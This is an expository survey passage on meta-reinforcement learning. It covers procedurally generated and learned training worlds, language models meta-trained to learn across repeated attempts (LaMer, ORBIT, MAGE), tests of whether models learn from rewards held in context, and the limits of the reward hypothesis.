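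Researchers still use the generator, often with changes to how the agent learns. In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026), the agent first practises on goals it sets for itself and then faces the generator's goals. A designer still has to choose how situations translate into goals, and this choice affects how hard it is for the agent to generalise later. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the simulator's record of every hidden rule to compute the sequence of subgoals that solves each task. It then uses that sequence to create descriptions in words as an additional training signal. This works within the generator, but a new environment would not come with these solutions.

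### Randomly generated worlds

XLand's rules reflect human ideas about objects, such as that they can be near each other or hidden from view. A generator can leave out most of these ideas and draw the transition and reward tables of a small MDP at random, as Duan and colleagues did in some of their early tests. *OmniRL* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on hundreds of thousands of such tasks. An agent in these worlds can't rely on familiar objects or layouts, so it has to learn more general ways of using experience.

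FutureAGI's project page, *OmniRL*, says the project uses so many tasks because of the danger of memorising, a failure it calls *task recognition*.

A later version of the paper, *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds* (2025), names the generator AnyMDP and reports that better generalisation may require both more diverse tasks and longer adaptation. Similarly, preparing the robot for unusual positions of the mark made it slower to find the mark in the usual ones. Wang, Shao and colleagues conclude that researchers should prioritise an agent's eventual performance over its performance after a few attempts.

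Random tables are also limited as preparation for other environments. *ICR-RL* (2025) criticises OmniRL for handling only discrete states and actions and for needing to train on a massive amount of reinforcement learning data. A robot arm moves continuously, so OmniRL could not control it without first dividing its movements into separate steps. *ICR-RL* proposes instead using a general-purpose regression model that has never trained on reinforcement learning data.

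### Worlds generated by learned models

Another way to widen the range of tasks is to generate the environment with a neural network. A *world model* learns from recordings to predict what an agent will observe after each action. Once trained, it can replace the simulator, so nobody has to write the environment's rules by hand.

Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (*Imagined Autocurricula*, 2025) trained agents entirely inside a learned world model, using an automatic curriculum to select useful worlds. They report strong performance in held-out game environments, although the world model had learned from a narrower set of recordings. This is evidence that training in imagined worlds can transfer to actual game environments, including ones beyond the recorded data. The test environments were procedurally generated, however, so the result does not show that the agents could cope with the physical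 world.

World models for robots are an attempt at that larger step. *World-Gymnast* (2026) improves a robot's policy by reinforcement learning inside a learned model, and this training can start from new images or unfamiliar instructions. It includes examples of such a policy opening a drawer and putting an eggplant in a sink. These show that a policy can perform a task in some conditions, but not how reliably it does so on a real robot.

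An agent trained in a generated world still has to be given a goal. In *RoboScape-R* (2025), a world model creates an image of the finished task from an instruction and the starting scene. The robot's policy then earns reward for making its current view resemble that image, plus a separate, occasional reward. The designer no longer has to write a reward function for each task but still decides that resemblance to a generated image counts as success, so the policy learns the wrong task if the image is wrong.

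Researchers have also tried training in simple worlds as preparation for very different tasks. *Enhancing Vision-Language Model Training with Reinforcement Learning in Synthetic Worlds* (2025) trained models that handle both images and text in lightweight simulators, and reports gains in spatial reasoning and in using websites, among other things. These gains extend well beyond the training worlds, although such models have already learned a great deal before the reinforcement learning begins. The paper proposes using a growing collection of small, lightweight environments, instead of a single realistic one, to find out how many distinct types of interaction are needed for each further gain in transfer.

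## Language models trained to learn from repeated attempts

An agent like AdA starts meta-training with random weights, so it has to learn how to see, move and remember before it can learn how to adapt. A language model has already been through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. From this it learns a good deal about mazes, shops and card games, and it can read the rules of a game it has never played. Pretraining in effect gives it a broad prior over the tasks that people might describe to it.

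A language model also has a memory in its *context*, the text from which it generates each word. The context can include a record of the model's earlier attempts at a task, and it then serves the same purpose as the hidden state in RL². But the model may still use this record poorly. Jiang and colleagues note that models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) often settle on a fixed way of acting and explore little at test time.

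### Why training on single episodes discourages investigation

In ordinary RL for language models, the model attempts each task several times, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. Each attempt starts without a record of the others, so what the model finds out in one can't help it in the next, and training gives no credit for finding it out.

Suppose a model gets a second attempt at a task if the first one fails. It can guess each time, with a 30% chance of success, or it can use the first attempt to investigate, which succeeds only 10% of the time but raises the chance of success on the second attempt to 90%. Guessing twice solves the task with probability $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.51$, while investigating first solves it with probability $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.91$. But a model trained on single episodes learns to guess, because a single guess succeeds more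 often than a single attempt spent investigating.

### LaMer: credit for later success

LaMer, the method that Jiang and colleagues introduced in December 2025, changes the return that training assigns to each action. If $g_t^{(h)}$ is the discounted return from step $t$ to the end of episode $h$, an action at that step receives

$$G_t^{(h)} = g_t^{(h)} + \sum_{k=h+1}^{H} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,k-h}\, g_0^{(k)}$$

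The sum adds the returns of all later episodes in the lifetime, each multiplied by a second discount factor, $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$, once for every episode it lies ahead. If $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is 0, the sum is just the ordinary return. In the example, guessing is worth $0.3 + 0.21\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ and investigating is worth $0.1 + 0.81\gamma_{\text{traj}}$, so investigating is better when $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ exceeds 1/3. Jiang and colleagues used 0.6 by default, which worked best in two of their environments, but 0.9 worked better in Minesweeper.

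A lifetime has up to three episodes, all from the same starting position, and ends early if the model succeeds. After a failure, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to do next. The reflection and the record of the attempt are both added to the context. Reward from later episodes also trains the reflection, so the model learns to write advice that helps it.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, on Minesweeper, and on Webshop, a simulated online shop where the model must buy a product that fits a description. They compared LaMer with several RL methods, using the same number of episodes for each update. LaMer took about twice as long to train because the episodes of a lifetime must run one after another. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by LaMer and by the best RL method.

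| Environment | RL, first attempt | RL, within three | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

After three attempts, LaMer led by about 12 points on Sokoban, 19 on Minesweeper and 14 on Webshop. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two figures.) On Minesweeper and Webshop it did worse than RL on the first attempt, as one would expect of a model that gives up some early success to gain information. In Sokoban, by contrast, the model can see the whole board from the start, so further attempts let it correct a bad plan but reveal no hidden facts.

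These scores count a task as solved if any attempt so far has succeeded, so they can rise without any learning. A model with a 44% chance of solving any Minesweeper board on each attempt, and no memory of earlier attempts, would solve 82% of boards within three attempts. The figure would be lower in practice because some boards are harder than others, but varied attempts alone could still raise the score. Jiang and colleagues found that LaMer's attempts were more varied than those of the RL model, so part of its lead may come from that variety, whether or not it learned from its failures.

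The contents of the memory did affect performance, though, which suggests that the model was using it. LaMer solved 56.4% of Sokoban boards and 80.5% of Minesweeper boards when Jiang and colleagues kept only the written reflections, but 34.8% and 69.5% when they kept only the raw records of past attempts. They suspect that the reflections work better because they are shorter and more focused.

LaMer kept its lead on harder boards, although both methods got worse. With the most boxes and mines tested, it led RL by about 10 points on Sokoban and 5 on Minesweeper. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the model trained on four types of chore and then attempted two new ones. LaMer succeeded 81.0% of the time at cooling an object and putting it away, compared with 58.1% for RL, and 50.2% of the time at putting away two objects, compared with 36.0%. The new chores were close to the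 old ones, since the training set included heating an object and putting it away.

### ORBIT: tests on unfamiliar games

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests transfer to different games. Its method, ORBIT, trains one model on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, with 512 versions of each. A lifetime is three episodes of one version, and hidden features such as the opponent's habits or the secret word stay the same throughout. The test games are Maze, where the model sees only its immediate surroundings, and Mastermind, where it must work out a hidden sequence from clues about its guesses. The model gets the full record of its earlier episodes, without a separate reflection step.

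ORBIT replaces the games' own rewards with a score of 1 for each episode in which the model completes the game's goal and 0 otherwise. A lifetime's score $R$ is the number of successful episodes. Lin and colleagues chose this rule to keep games with large rewards from dominating training, and to keep the model from collecting points for partial progress without finishing. All five games therefore share one scoring rule, but a person still had to specify what counts as completing each one.

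For each training task, the model plays four separate lifetimes. ORBIT then compares the score of each lifetime with the group's average:

$$\hat{A}^{(k)} = R^{(k)} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} R^{(j)}$$

If the scores are 0, 1, 1 and 2, the lifetime that scored 2 has an advantage of $+1$, and training makes all of its actions more probable. These actions can include those of a failed first episode, if what the model discovered there helped it succeed in the other two.

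In their main comparison, Lin and colleagues trained one copy of an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with ORBIT and another with ordinary RL on single episodes of the same five games. In the third episode of Maze, ORBIT's success rate was 0.55, compared with 0.45 for RL and 0.22 for the original model. In the third episode of Mastermind, it was 0.59, compared with 0.21 for RL and 0.27 for the original model. Unlike the scores for LaMer, these count only the third episode, so they can't rise just because the model has had more chances.

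The difference between the two kinds of training is clearest in Mastermind because an episode allows only three guesses. Three guesses are rarely enough to find the hidden sequence from scratch, but by the third episode a model can combine the clues from six earlier guesses. Mastermind resembles one of the training games, Wordle, which also gives clues about a hidden sequence. But the RL model had trained on Wordle too, and it did worse on Mastermind than the original model.

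In Maze, ordinary RL already produced most of the extra exploration. After failing the first episode, the original model visited an average of 1.64 new positions in the second, the RL model 4.11 and the ORBIT model 4.69. ORBIT's advantage in Maze may come as much from making better use of what it found as from exploring more.

With a 14-billion-parameter model, ORBIT roughly matched GPT-5.2, a leading commercial model of the time, on average across the two games. Lin and colleagues trained this larger model for a study of model size. They reported the checkpoint with the best third-episode success on the test games, which can make the results look better than they would on fresh games. Increasing model size helped most in the third episode and little in the first, so larger models seem to have been better mainly at using experience.

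Two test games are also a narrow basis for claims about learning in general. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they used few training games and that they stopped at three episodes because the model's context was limited to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Three episodes are too few to show whether a language model would keep improving over longer lifetimes, as some versions of AdA did.

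### Learning an opponent's habits

In *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the model has to discover how another player behaves. Qwen3-4B plays three games of tic-tac-toe or Kuhn poker, a simple poker game with three cards, against an opponent from a varied pool. In tic-tac-toe, the pool includes a search program, players that favour certain patterns, and a random player. The model isn't told which one it faces. Each opponent keeps the same strategy for all three games, so the model never has to detect a change in strategy.

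MAGE rewards each episode for improving on the one before it, by $R(\tau_h) - R(\tau_{h-1})$, where $R(\tau_0) = 0$. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the return of the last episode, because the earlier returns cancel. The model can then lose early games while it learns about the opponent without lowering its total reward. However, Yang and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.6 between episodes, so the first game still has some weight.

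If training compares lifetimes against different opponents in the pool, a careless win over the random player scores higher than a skilful draw against the search program. MAGE therefore compares lifetimes only when they are against the same opponent. This raised its success rate in tic-tac-toe from 54.7% to 67.2%. LaMer reached 60.2% and ordinary RL reached 41.4%.

The other results are harder to interpret. In Kuhn poker, MAGE and ordinary RL both scored 65.6%, which Yang and colleagues describe as the theoretical limit, but the untrained model scored 64.8%. In tic-tac-toe, MAGE's share of drawn games rose from 81.2% to 100% against a stronger search program than any it faced in training. Yang and colleagues say their main measure counts a success in any attempt so far. If this applies to the draws, a player with an 81.2% chance of drawing each game would reach 99% within three games without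 learning anything.

### Whether untrained models already learn from reward

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, argue that pretrained language models can do reinforcement learning in context, without meta-training. After each attempt, the researchers gave the model a number labelled as a reward. The next prompt contained all the earlier attempts with their rewards, and an instruction either to try something different or to improve on the best attempts.

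One of their tests was the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played the game and supplied the rewards by judging how likely each partial solution was to reach 24. Within 50 attempts it solved 90% of the puzzles, compared with 49% when it made independent attempts and the experimenters used the correct answers to pick the best one. Extra attempts alone therefore can't explain the gain. Performance also fell when Song and colleagues set all rewards to 0 or kept only the last three attempts in the context.

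Such a gain could still come mostly from reading the past attempts, with the rewards playing only a small part. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested this on programming problems and on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments that Song and colleagues had also used. They kept the attempts unchanged but reversed the rewards, so that the worst attempts appeared best. In other versions, they randomized or removed the rewards. The model, Qwen-3.5-9B, improved almost as much in every case as with the correct rewards. Reversing the rewards lowered its programming scores only slightly.

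Kwon and colleagues then gave six models the same five past attempts at each programming problem and varied only the rewards. The models did better with the true rewards than with either random or reversed ones in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem. In another 133, the models did better with a memory than without one, but true rewards helped no more than false ones. In the remaining 213, the memory didn't improve their results.

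The past attempts themselves had a much larger effect, because the models tended to copy them. Showing Qwen-3.5-9B ten earlier programs, without rewards, raised the share of its answers that matched one of them from 16.3% to 34.3%. Even the worst program in the set became more likely to reappear. Adding the true rewards pushed the model only weakly toward better programs. By one measure, the reward had about 14% of the effect of showing the program at all.

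The two sets of results conflict on ScienceWorld, where Song and colleagues found that rewards mattered. They used a different model, GPT-4.1 mini, and their control showed it a reward of 0 for every attempt, which may have misled it in a way that omitting rewards would not. The models that Kwon and colleagues tested were small or medium-sized and often didn't improve at all, so larger models may respond more strongly to rewards. Still, their experiments undermine the inference that a model is doing reinforcement learning if it improves as its context fills with attempts and rewards, because it may be learning very little from the rewards.

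### Separating pretraining from meta-training

The experiments with LaMer and ORBIT roughly indicate how much each factor contributes to performance. The table gives success rates in percent. In the first three environments, a success on any of three attempts counts, and the RL model has the same kind of memory as LaMer. In Maze and Mastermind, only the third attempt counts.

| Environment | Untrained model with memory | RL on single episodes, with memory | Meta-RL |
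|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 12.1 | 47.9 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 9.8 | 60.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 3.5 | 74.0 | 89.1 |
| Maze (not in training) | 22 | 45 | 55 |
| Mastermind (not in training) | 27 | 21 | 59 |

In the first three environments, ordinary RL accounts for about four fifths of the improvement over the untrained model, so most of what these models learned was how to play the game. Meta-training added another 8 to 15 points. Ordinary RL also accounts for most of the improvement in Maze, but in Mastermind all of it comes from meta-training. The value of training across episodes therefore depends heavily on how much a task requires combining information from several attempts.

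The untrained scores also depend on how much the model is allowed to reason before it acts. Jiang and colleagues ran the untrained Qwen3-4B without its extended "thinking" mode, and it solved 12.1% of Sokoban boards when it wrote reflections between attempts. Yang and colleagues turned this mode on, and the untrained model solved 43.8% with the same reflection technique. Their tests may differ in other ways, such as the number of attempts, but a weak untrained score clearly isn't a fixed measure of what the model learned in pretraining.

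Every model in the table was pretrained, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of pretraining, but the amount of further training gives an indirect idea of it. ORBIT updated the model 100 times, using fewer than 800,000 moves (at most about 25,600 lifetimes of up to 30 moves each). AdA needed 100 billion steps. The ratio isn't a fair measure of efficiency, because XLand is a much more complicated world than Wordle and a language model may write a long chain of reasoning before each move. But training on five games could hardly have taught a network with random weights to read the rules of Mastermind and play it.

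*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) introduces tests that can show which part of learning a model has improved at. In one test, the model plays ten rounds of guessing a number between 1 and 1,000. It isn't told that the answer is always either 137 or 793. In the first round, the best approach is to keep halving the range, which takes up to ten guesses. After a few rounds, a model that has learned that the answers repeat needs only one or two guesses.

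Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes never looked for a pattern in tasks like this, or found it but did not act on it reliably. When the prompt stated the pattern, they sometimes relied on it so heavily that they did worse at the task itself. Stronger models were already available, and they may not fail in these ways. Mittal and colleagues also trained models with RL on whole sequences of rounds, and the improvement carried over to new patterns and new games.

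To find the source of the improvement, they had one model play the first $K$ rounds and then handed its full record to another model, which played the rest. Let $R_{\text{tail}}(A \to C)$ be the total reward in the later rounds when model $A$ plays first and model $C$ takes over. The exploration gain of model $B$ over model $A$ is

$$R_{\text{tail}}(B \to C) - R_{\text{tail}}(A \to C)$$

Since $C$ plays the later rounds in both cases, any difference must come from how informative the first player's record was. Keeping the first player the same and changing the second measures exploitation, meaning how well a model uses a given record. If $A$ is a model before meta-training and $B$ is the same model afterwards, the test shows which of these abilities meta-training improved beyond pretraining. Mittal and colleagues found that training on sequences improved both, with the larger gain in exploration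 in some games and in exploitation in others.

*Meta-TTL* (2026) makes an even closer comparison because it does not change the model's weights. It optimises the instructions for a second model, GPT-5, which revises the game-playing agent between episodes. One control uses the same models with unoptimised instructions, so pretraining is identical in both conditions. The games are text adventures, and one of the three held-out games, *Zork 3*, is a sequel to a training game.

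Another way to isolate the ability to learn is to keep the agent from bringing notes from its training tasks. In *MetaExp* (2026), the agent starts each new group of tasks with fixed weights and an empty store of experience, which it fills with skills it writes for itself. *MetaExp* reports that the agent keeps improving on unfamiliar groups of tasks as the store grows, and takes this as evidence that the skill of learning from experience transfers.

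A model that adapts through its context can also keep updating its weights after deployment. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compared these two kinds of adaptation on four benchmarks. Adapting in context gave the largest gain of any single method, and adding RL weight updates improved the average result for every context-management method tested.

The reversed-reward test would be especially informative for models like LaMer and ORBIT. The recurrent agent built by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues did no better than chance without its reward input. If false feedback also made a meta-trained language model much worse but hardly affected the original model, meta-training would have taught the model to learn from feedback. If false feedback hardly affected either model, the gains from meta-training would have to come from something else, such as more varied attempts or better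 use of what the model observed.

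## What a fixed reward is, and which part of it many tasks remove

The agents described so far trained on anything from two slot machines to billions of XLand tasks, and the tasks usually had different reward functions. Whether such an agent has a fixed reward depends on what "fixed" means, which can be any of the following.

| What stays the same | On the robot's floor | What training on many tasks changes |
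|---|---|---|
| The reward function, from one task to the next | The mark always lies in the top right corner | Each task can have its own reward function |
| The reward function, within a lifetime | The mark stays put until the program draws a new task | Nothing, unless the designer lets the task change partway through |
| The scoring rule for the whole of training | The program averages the robot's returns over all positions of the mark | Nothing |

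Most meta-reinforcement learning does not require all tasks to share a reward function. In *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021), for example, the tasks have the same dynamics and differ only in their rewards.

The reward function normally stays the same within a lifetime, as in *Estimating Disentangled Belief about Hidden State and Hidden Task for Meta-RL* (2021). A designer can also make it change during a lifetime, as in the earlier example of a risky arm whose reward switched between 1 and 0.

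The scoring rule is harder to get rid of, because a collection of reward functions is equivalent to a single one.

### How many reward functions become one

The argument has four steps.

1. Each task $m$ has its own reward function $R_m$. On the robot's floor, $R_m(s, a)$ is the probability that move $a$ from square $s$ takes the robot into square $m$, where the mark lies.
2. As in the POMDP described earlier, the full state is the pair $(s, m)$, and the agent can't see $m$. With 100 squares and 100 positions of the mark, the floor has 10,000 such states.
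3. Define $R((s, m), a) = R_m(s, a)$. This is one function, and it stays the same throughout training. When the program moves the mark, the input to the function changes, but the function doesn't.
4. Training raises the expected return under this function, with $m$ drawn from $p(m)$. That expected return is the outer score.

An agent trained on many tasks is therefore also trained with one reward function in a single, larger environment that it can only partly observe. The robot's reward function gives 1 for entering the marked square, wherever that square is.

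Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, wrote out this larger environment in full. In the notation used here, its transition function is

$$P\big((s', m') \mid (s, m), a\big) = \delta(m' - m)\, P_m(s' \mid s, a)$$

In the formula, only the factor $\delta(m' - m)$ keeps the reward function $R_m$ constant within a lifetime, by ruling out any change of task. If the designer replaces this factor with a probability $T(m' \mid m)$ of switching tasks, the mark can move while the robot is looking for it. The combined function $R$ still doesn't change, because it already covers every position of the mark.

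The agent can't calculate this reward until it has some information about the task, but the training program can, because it sampled the task. Humplik and colleagues used the program's description of each task to train a network that infers the task from the agent's experience. They note that this is possible because researchers typically design the task distribution themselves.

### Where the designer's choices sit

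The designer of a single task writes one reward function, but the designer of a task distribution must first decide what can vary between tasks. *Procedural generation of meta-reinforcement learning tasks* (2023) describes a family of tasks as a template in which some quantities are variables and the rest are the same in every task. In its two-armed bandit, the program redraws the two reward probabilities for each task. The template fixes everything else, including the rule that rewards come from pulling an arm.

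The designer also decides how often each task appears, how large its rewards are, which episodes count and how to combine the results. Some of these decisions determine what the agent should do when tasks conflict.

Suppose an agent has to choose once between left and right without knowing which of two tasks it is in. In task A, left gives a reward of 1 and right gives 0. In task B, left gives 0 and right gives 10. If the tasks are equally common, the average reward is 0.5 for going left and 5 for going right, so the agent should go right. If A is three times as common as B, the averages are 0.75 for left and 2.5 for right, so the agent should still go right, even though it will get no reward three quarters of the time. Going left is better only when A is more than ten times as common as B.

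If right gave a reward of 1 in task B instead of 10, the agent should go left when A is drawn three times as often as B, since left would earn 0.75 on average and right 0.25. Making B's reward ten times as large has the same effect on the choice as drawing B ten times as often relative to A. The best action depends on both the two reward functions and the weights, which the designer chose.

Lin and colleagues scored each of their five games 1 for success and 0 for failure. This rule also sets weights, because it makes a win at Blackjack worth as much as a solved Wordle.

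### When a curriculum changes the weights

An automatic curriculum can change the weights during training without anyone intending it. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* with a game in which the agent passes through up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and then eats an apple or a banana. Only one is correct, and the agent can't find out which. A correct apple gives a reward of 3 and a correct banana gives 10. The apple is correct 70% of the time, so always eating the apple gives an average reward of $0.7 \times 3 = 2.1$ and always eating the banana gives $0.3 \times 10 = 3$. The apple is the better choice only if it is correct more than $10/13$, or about 77%, of the time.

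One curriculum chose both the room layout and the correct fruit. It picked whatever the agent was currently getting wrong, so the better choice kept switching during training, and these agents performed worst. Drawing everything at random kept the right probabilities, but the agents struggled to get through the rooms and averaged only about 1. Agents performed best with a curriculum that varied only the rooms and left the apple correct 70% of the time.

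That solution fails when the agent needs extra practice with the uncertain part itself. In a second experiment, a simulated racing car drove on tracks with patches of invisible ice. Under the target conditions, ice covered only about 6% of the track on average. Training on much icier tracks teaches the car to handle ice, but may also make it too cautious when ice is rare. A method called SAMPLR still trains the car on icy tracks, but calculates the consequences of each action using the likelihood of ice under the target conditions, given what the car has experienced so far. On tracks with 40% ice, SAMPLR scored 195, compared with 95 for training on random tracks and 75 for a curriculum that didn't adjust the ice. Under the target conditions, it scored 616, about the same as that curriculum's 618.

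SAMPLR therefore separates how often an agent practises in a situation from how much that situation counts. But it requires the true frequencies, which the designer has to supply or estimate. The curriculum can automate the choice of training tasks, but the designer still has to decide which average the agent should maximise.

### When the weights stop mattering

There is an important exception. Let $V_m(\pi)$ be the expected lifetime return of policy $\pi$ in task $m$. The outer score is then

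$$\sum_m p(m)\, V_m(\pi)$$

If the agent can identify every task without losing any reward and can store a good policy for each, it can maximise each term of the sum separately. Multiplying a term by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour maximises it, so the best policy is the same for all positive weights.

Suppose a sign in front of the agent shows whether it is in task A or task B. The best policy is to go left in A and right in B. This is true whether A is three times or a thousand times as common as B, and whether going right in B gives a reward of 10 or 1.

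Jiang, Dennis and colleagues prove a version of this result, in which changing the task frequencies leaves the best policy unchanged if the agent's history fully determines the task and training includes every task that can occur in use. They add that the problem of task frequencies altering the best policy doesn't arise in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, where the agent observes its goal.

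If identifying the task reduces the agent's reward, the weights matter again, because they determine whether the agent should identify it. Suppose reading the sign reduces the reward by 0.6. If A and B are equally common, an agent that reads it earns $0.5 + 5 - 0.6 = 4.9$ on average, which is less than the 5 it would earn by going right without reading it. If A is three times as common as B, reading the sign earns $0.75 + 2.5 - 0.6 = 2.65$, which is more than the 2.5 from going right.

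Limited capacity has a similar effect. A network too small to store a good policy for every task will get a higher outer score by neglecting tasks with little weight. Even a large network may learn the heavily weighted tasks first and still do badly on the others when training stops.

This exception is the strongest support for the view that many tasks remove the fixed reward. When it holds, the averaging has no effect on the best policy, and the scoring rule is in effect a list of separate rewards. But someone still has to provide the list. If the designer wrote the reward for task B incorrectly, an agent that identifies task B perfectly will do the wrong thing there.

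### Whether a reward can express every goal

Even a long list of rewards would leave out any goals that no reward can express. The reward hypothesis, which Sutton and Barto use to justify rewards, implies that no such goals exist. Murphy notes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". The later thesis that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence is a separate claim.

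Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) made this precise in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They define a goal as a set of preferences between *prospects*. A prospect is a probability distribution over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. They prove that a reward function can express these preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

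| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good | Pursue both justice and mercy, with no view on how they compare |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Prefer each of three routes to the next, in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference | Deliver as many parcels as possible while average breakages stay below a limit |
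| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Never accept any risk of injury for any number of parcels |
| Temporal $\gamma$-indifference | Adding the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on that step | Keep moving in one direction, whichever it is |

The first four conditions come from a classic theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Preferences that satisfy them can be represented by a utility $u$, a number for each history, such that the prospect with the higher expected utility is always the preferred one. With the fifth condition, the utility can be built up one step at a time:

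$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h)$$

Here $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with step $t$ placed before it, $r(t)$ is the reward for that step, and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount that may differ between steps. A reward like $r$ is called *Markov* because it depends only on the latest step.

Bowling and colleagues extend the result to cases where the goal belongs to a designer whose observations differ from the agent's. This setup fits meta-training, where the designer knows the task but the agent doesn't.

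Adding tasks doesn't relax the five conditions. The outer score is the expected sum of a single reward over the combined states $(s, m)$, so a designer who ranks policies by it still has to accept, for example, that any two policies are comparable.

### A goal with a limit

The parcel goal in the table is an example of what this rules out. Suppose a delivery robot can work carefully, delivering 5 parcels a day and breaking none, or fast, delivering 10 and breaking one. The owner wants as many deliveries as possible, with an average of no more than 0.5 breakages a day. Careful work is better because fast work exceeds that limit.

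Now suppose the robot tosses a coin each morning and stays at home if it comes up heads. If it works carefully on the other days, it averages 2.5 deliveries and no breakages. If it works fast, it averages 5 deliveries and 0.5 breakages, which is within the limit, so fast work is now better. Mixing each option with the same third one, staying at home, has reversed the preference, which breaks the independence condition.

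The best plan is to toss a coin between careful and fast work, which gives an average of 7.5 deliveries and 0.5 breakages. No reward can make this plan worth more than both options, because its expected reward is the average of theirs. At best, the owner can set a penalty of 5 for each breakage, which makes careful work, fast work and the coin toss all worth 5.

Adding more tasks only appears to help. The owner could create a "careful" task and a "fast" task, use each on half the days, and tell the robot which one applies. The robot would then behave as the owner wants, but only because the owner had already worked out the best plan and set the task frequencies to match it.

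In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue that many biological goals have this form. They accept that having several drives is not a problem in itself. An animal may value water more when thirsty, but its thirst can be part of the state, just as the task can. They think the problem is that variables such as body temperature have lethal limits, so the animal has to keep them within bounds instead of maximising anything.

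This argument works for limits on an average, as in the parcel example. It is weaker when crossing the limit kills the animal. An ordinary reward can represent such a limit with a large penalty for dying, as long as the animal will accept some very small risk of death for food.

### A goal that depends on earlier steps

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of goals that no Markov reward can express in a given environment. One is to always move in the same direction on a grid, where the agent may choose any of the four directions but has to keep to it.

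The problem already appears with two junctions. Suppose turning left at both or right at both is acceptable, but mixing the two is not. A reward that expresses this goal has to give left-left and right-right the highest value. Since both are best policies, left and right must each be a best action at both junctions. But then left-right and right-left also have the highest value, so the reward does not exclude them.

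Such goals are not rare. Abel and colleagues took small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and repeatedly drew a random set of policies to count as acceptable. In nearly all the settings they tried, there were some sets that no reward could express. Rewards could express a smaller share of the sets when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward if one exists and otherwise reports that none does.

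The same-direction goal violates the fifth condition in the table. Turning left at the second junction is better than turning right if the first turn was left, and worse if it was right. No discount can represent this dependence on the earlier step. Bowling and colleagues note that a larger state solves the problem. If the state at the second junction includes the previous turn, the reward can be 1 for repeating it.

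Adding more tasks does not achieve the original goal. The designer could create a "left" task and a "right" task, each with its own reward, and tell the agent which it is in. The agent would then always keep to one direction, but only because the task is now part of the state. This goal is also narrower than the original, since the agent no longer chooses the direction. If nobody tells the agent which task it is in, it will try left, earn nothing and switch to right, which the original goal forbids.

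Abel and colleagues also prove that a goal can be expressible as a reward in each of several environments even though no single reward function works in all of them. A designer restricted to one function of the visible state and action could not express such a goal everywhere. A task distribution removes this restriction because each environment can have its own $R_m$. Many tasks do help here, but the designer has to know which reward suits each environment, and the agent may have to find out which environment it is in.

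### Goals that cannot be compared

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) raises a more philosophical objection to the completeness condition. It draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of whether some values can be compared at all. There may be no common measure for happiness and justice, or for a walk on the beach and a breakfast. A reward function has to give each of them a number, so it can't express a goal that leaves them unranked.

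Having no ranking is different from finding two things equally good. If someone values a walk and a breakfast equally, adding a cup of coffee to the breakfast should make it better than the walk. If they have no basis for comparing the two, they may still have none after the coffee is added. A reward function can represent equal value by giving both options the same number, but it can't represent the absence of a ranking.

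A designer can partly avoid comparing justice with happiness by putting them in separate tasks, so that each task's reward measures only one of them. But the outer score adds the two tasks together, so their frequencies and the sizes of their rewards act as an exchange rate between justice and happiness. This rate doesn't affect the best policy if the agent can identify each task without losing reward and has the capacity for both. Otherwise, it may affect what the agent does, and the designer has still made the comparison. When one decision affects both, they can't be put in separate tasks, and a single reward has to weigh them against each other.

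Hamidi and Deacon make a related argument about evolution, which produces organisms for different niches without ranking them. Grass isn't better or worse than grasshoppers. This is a good reason not to describe evolution as maximising a single reward, but it is less relevant to an agent's goals. The conditions apply to the preferences of whoever holds the goal, and a grasshopper doesn't need a preference between its own niche and that of grass.

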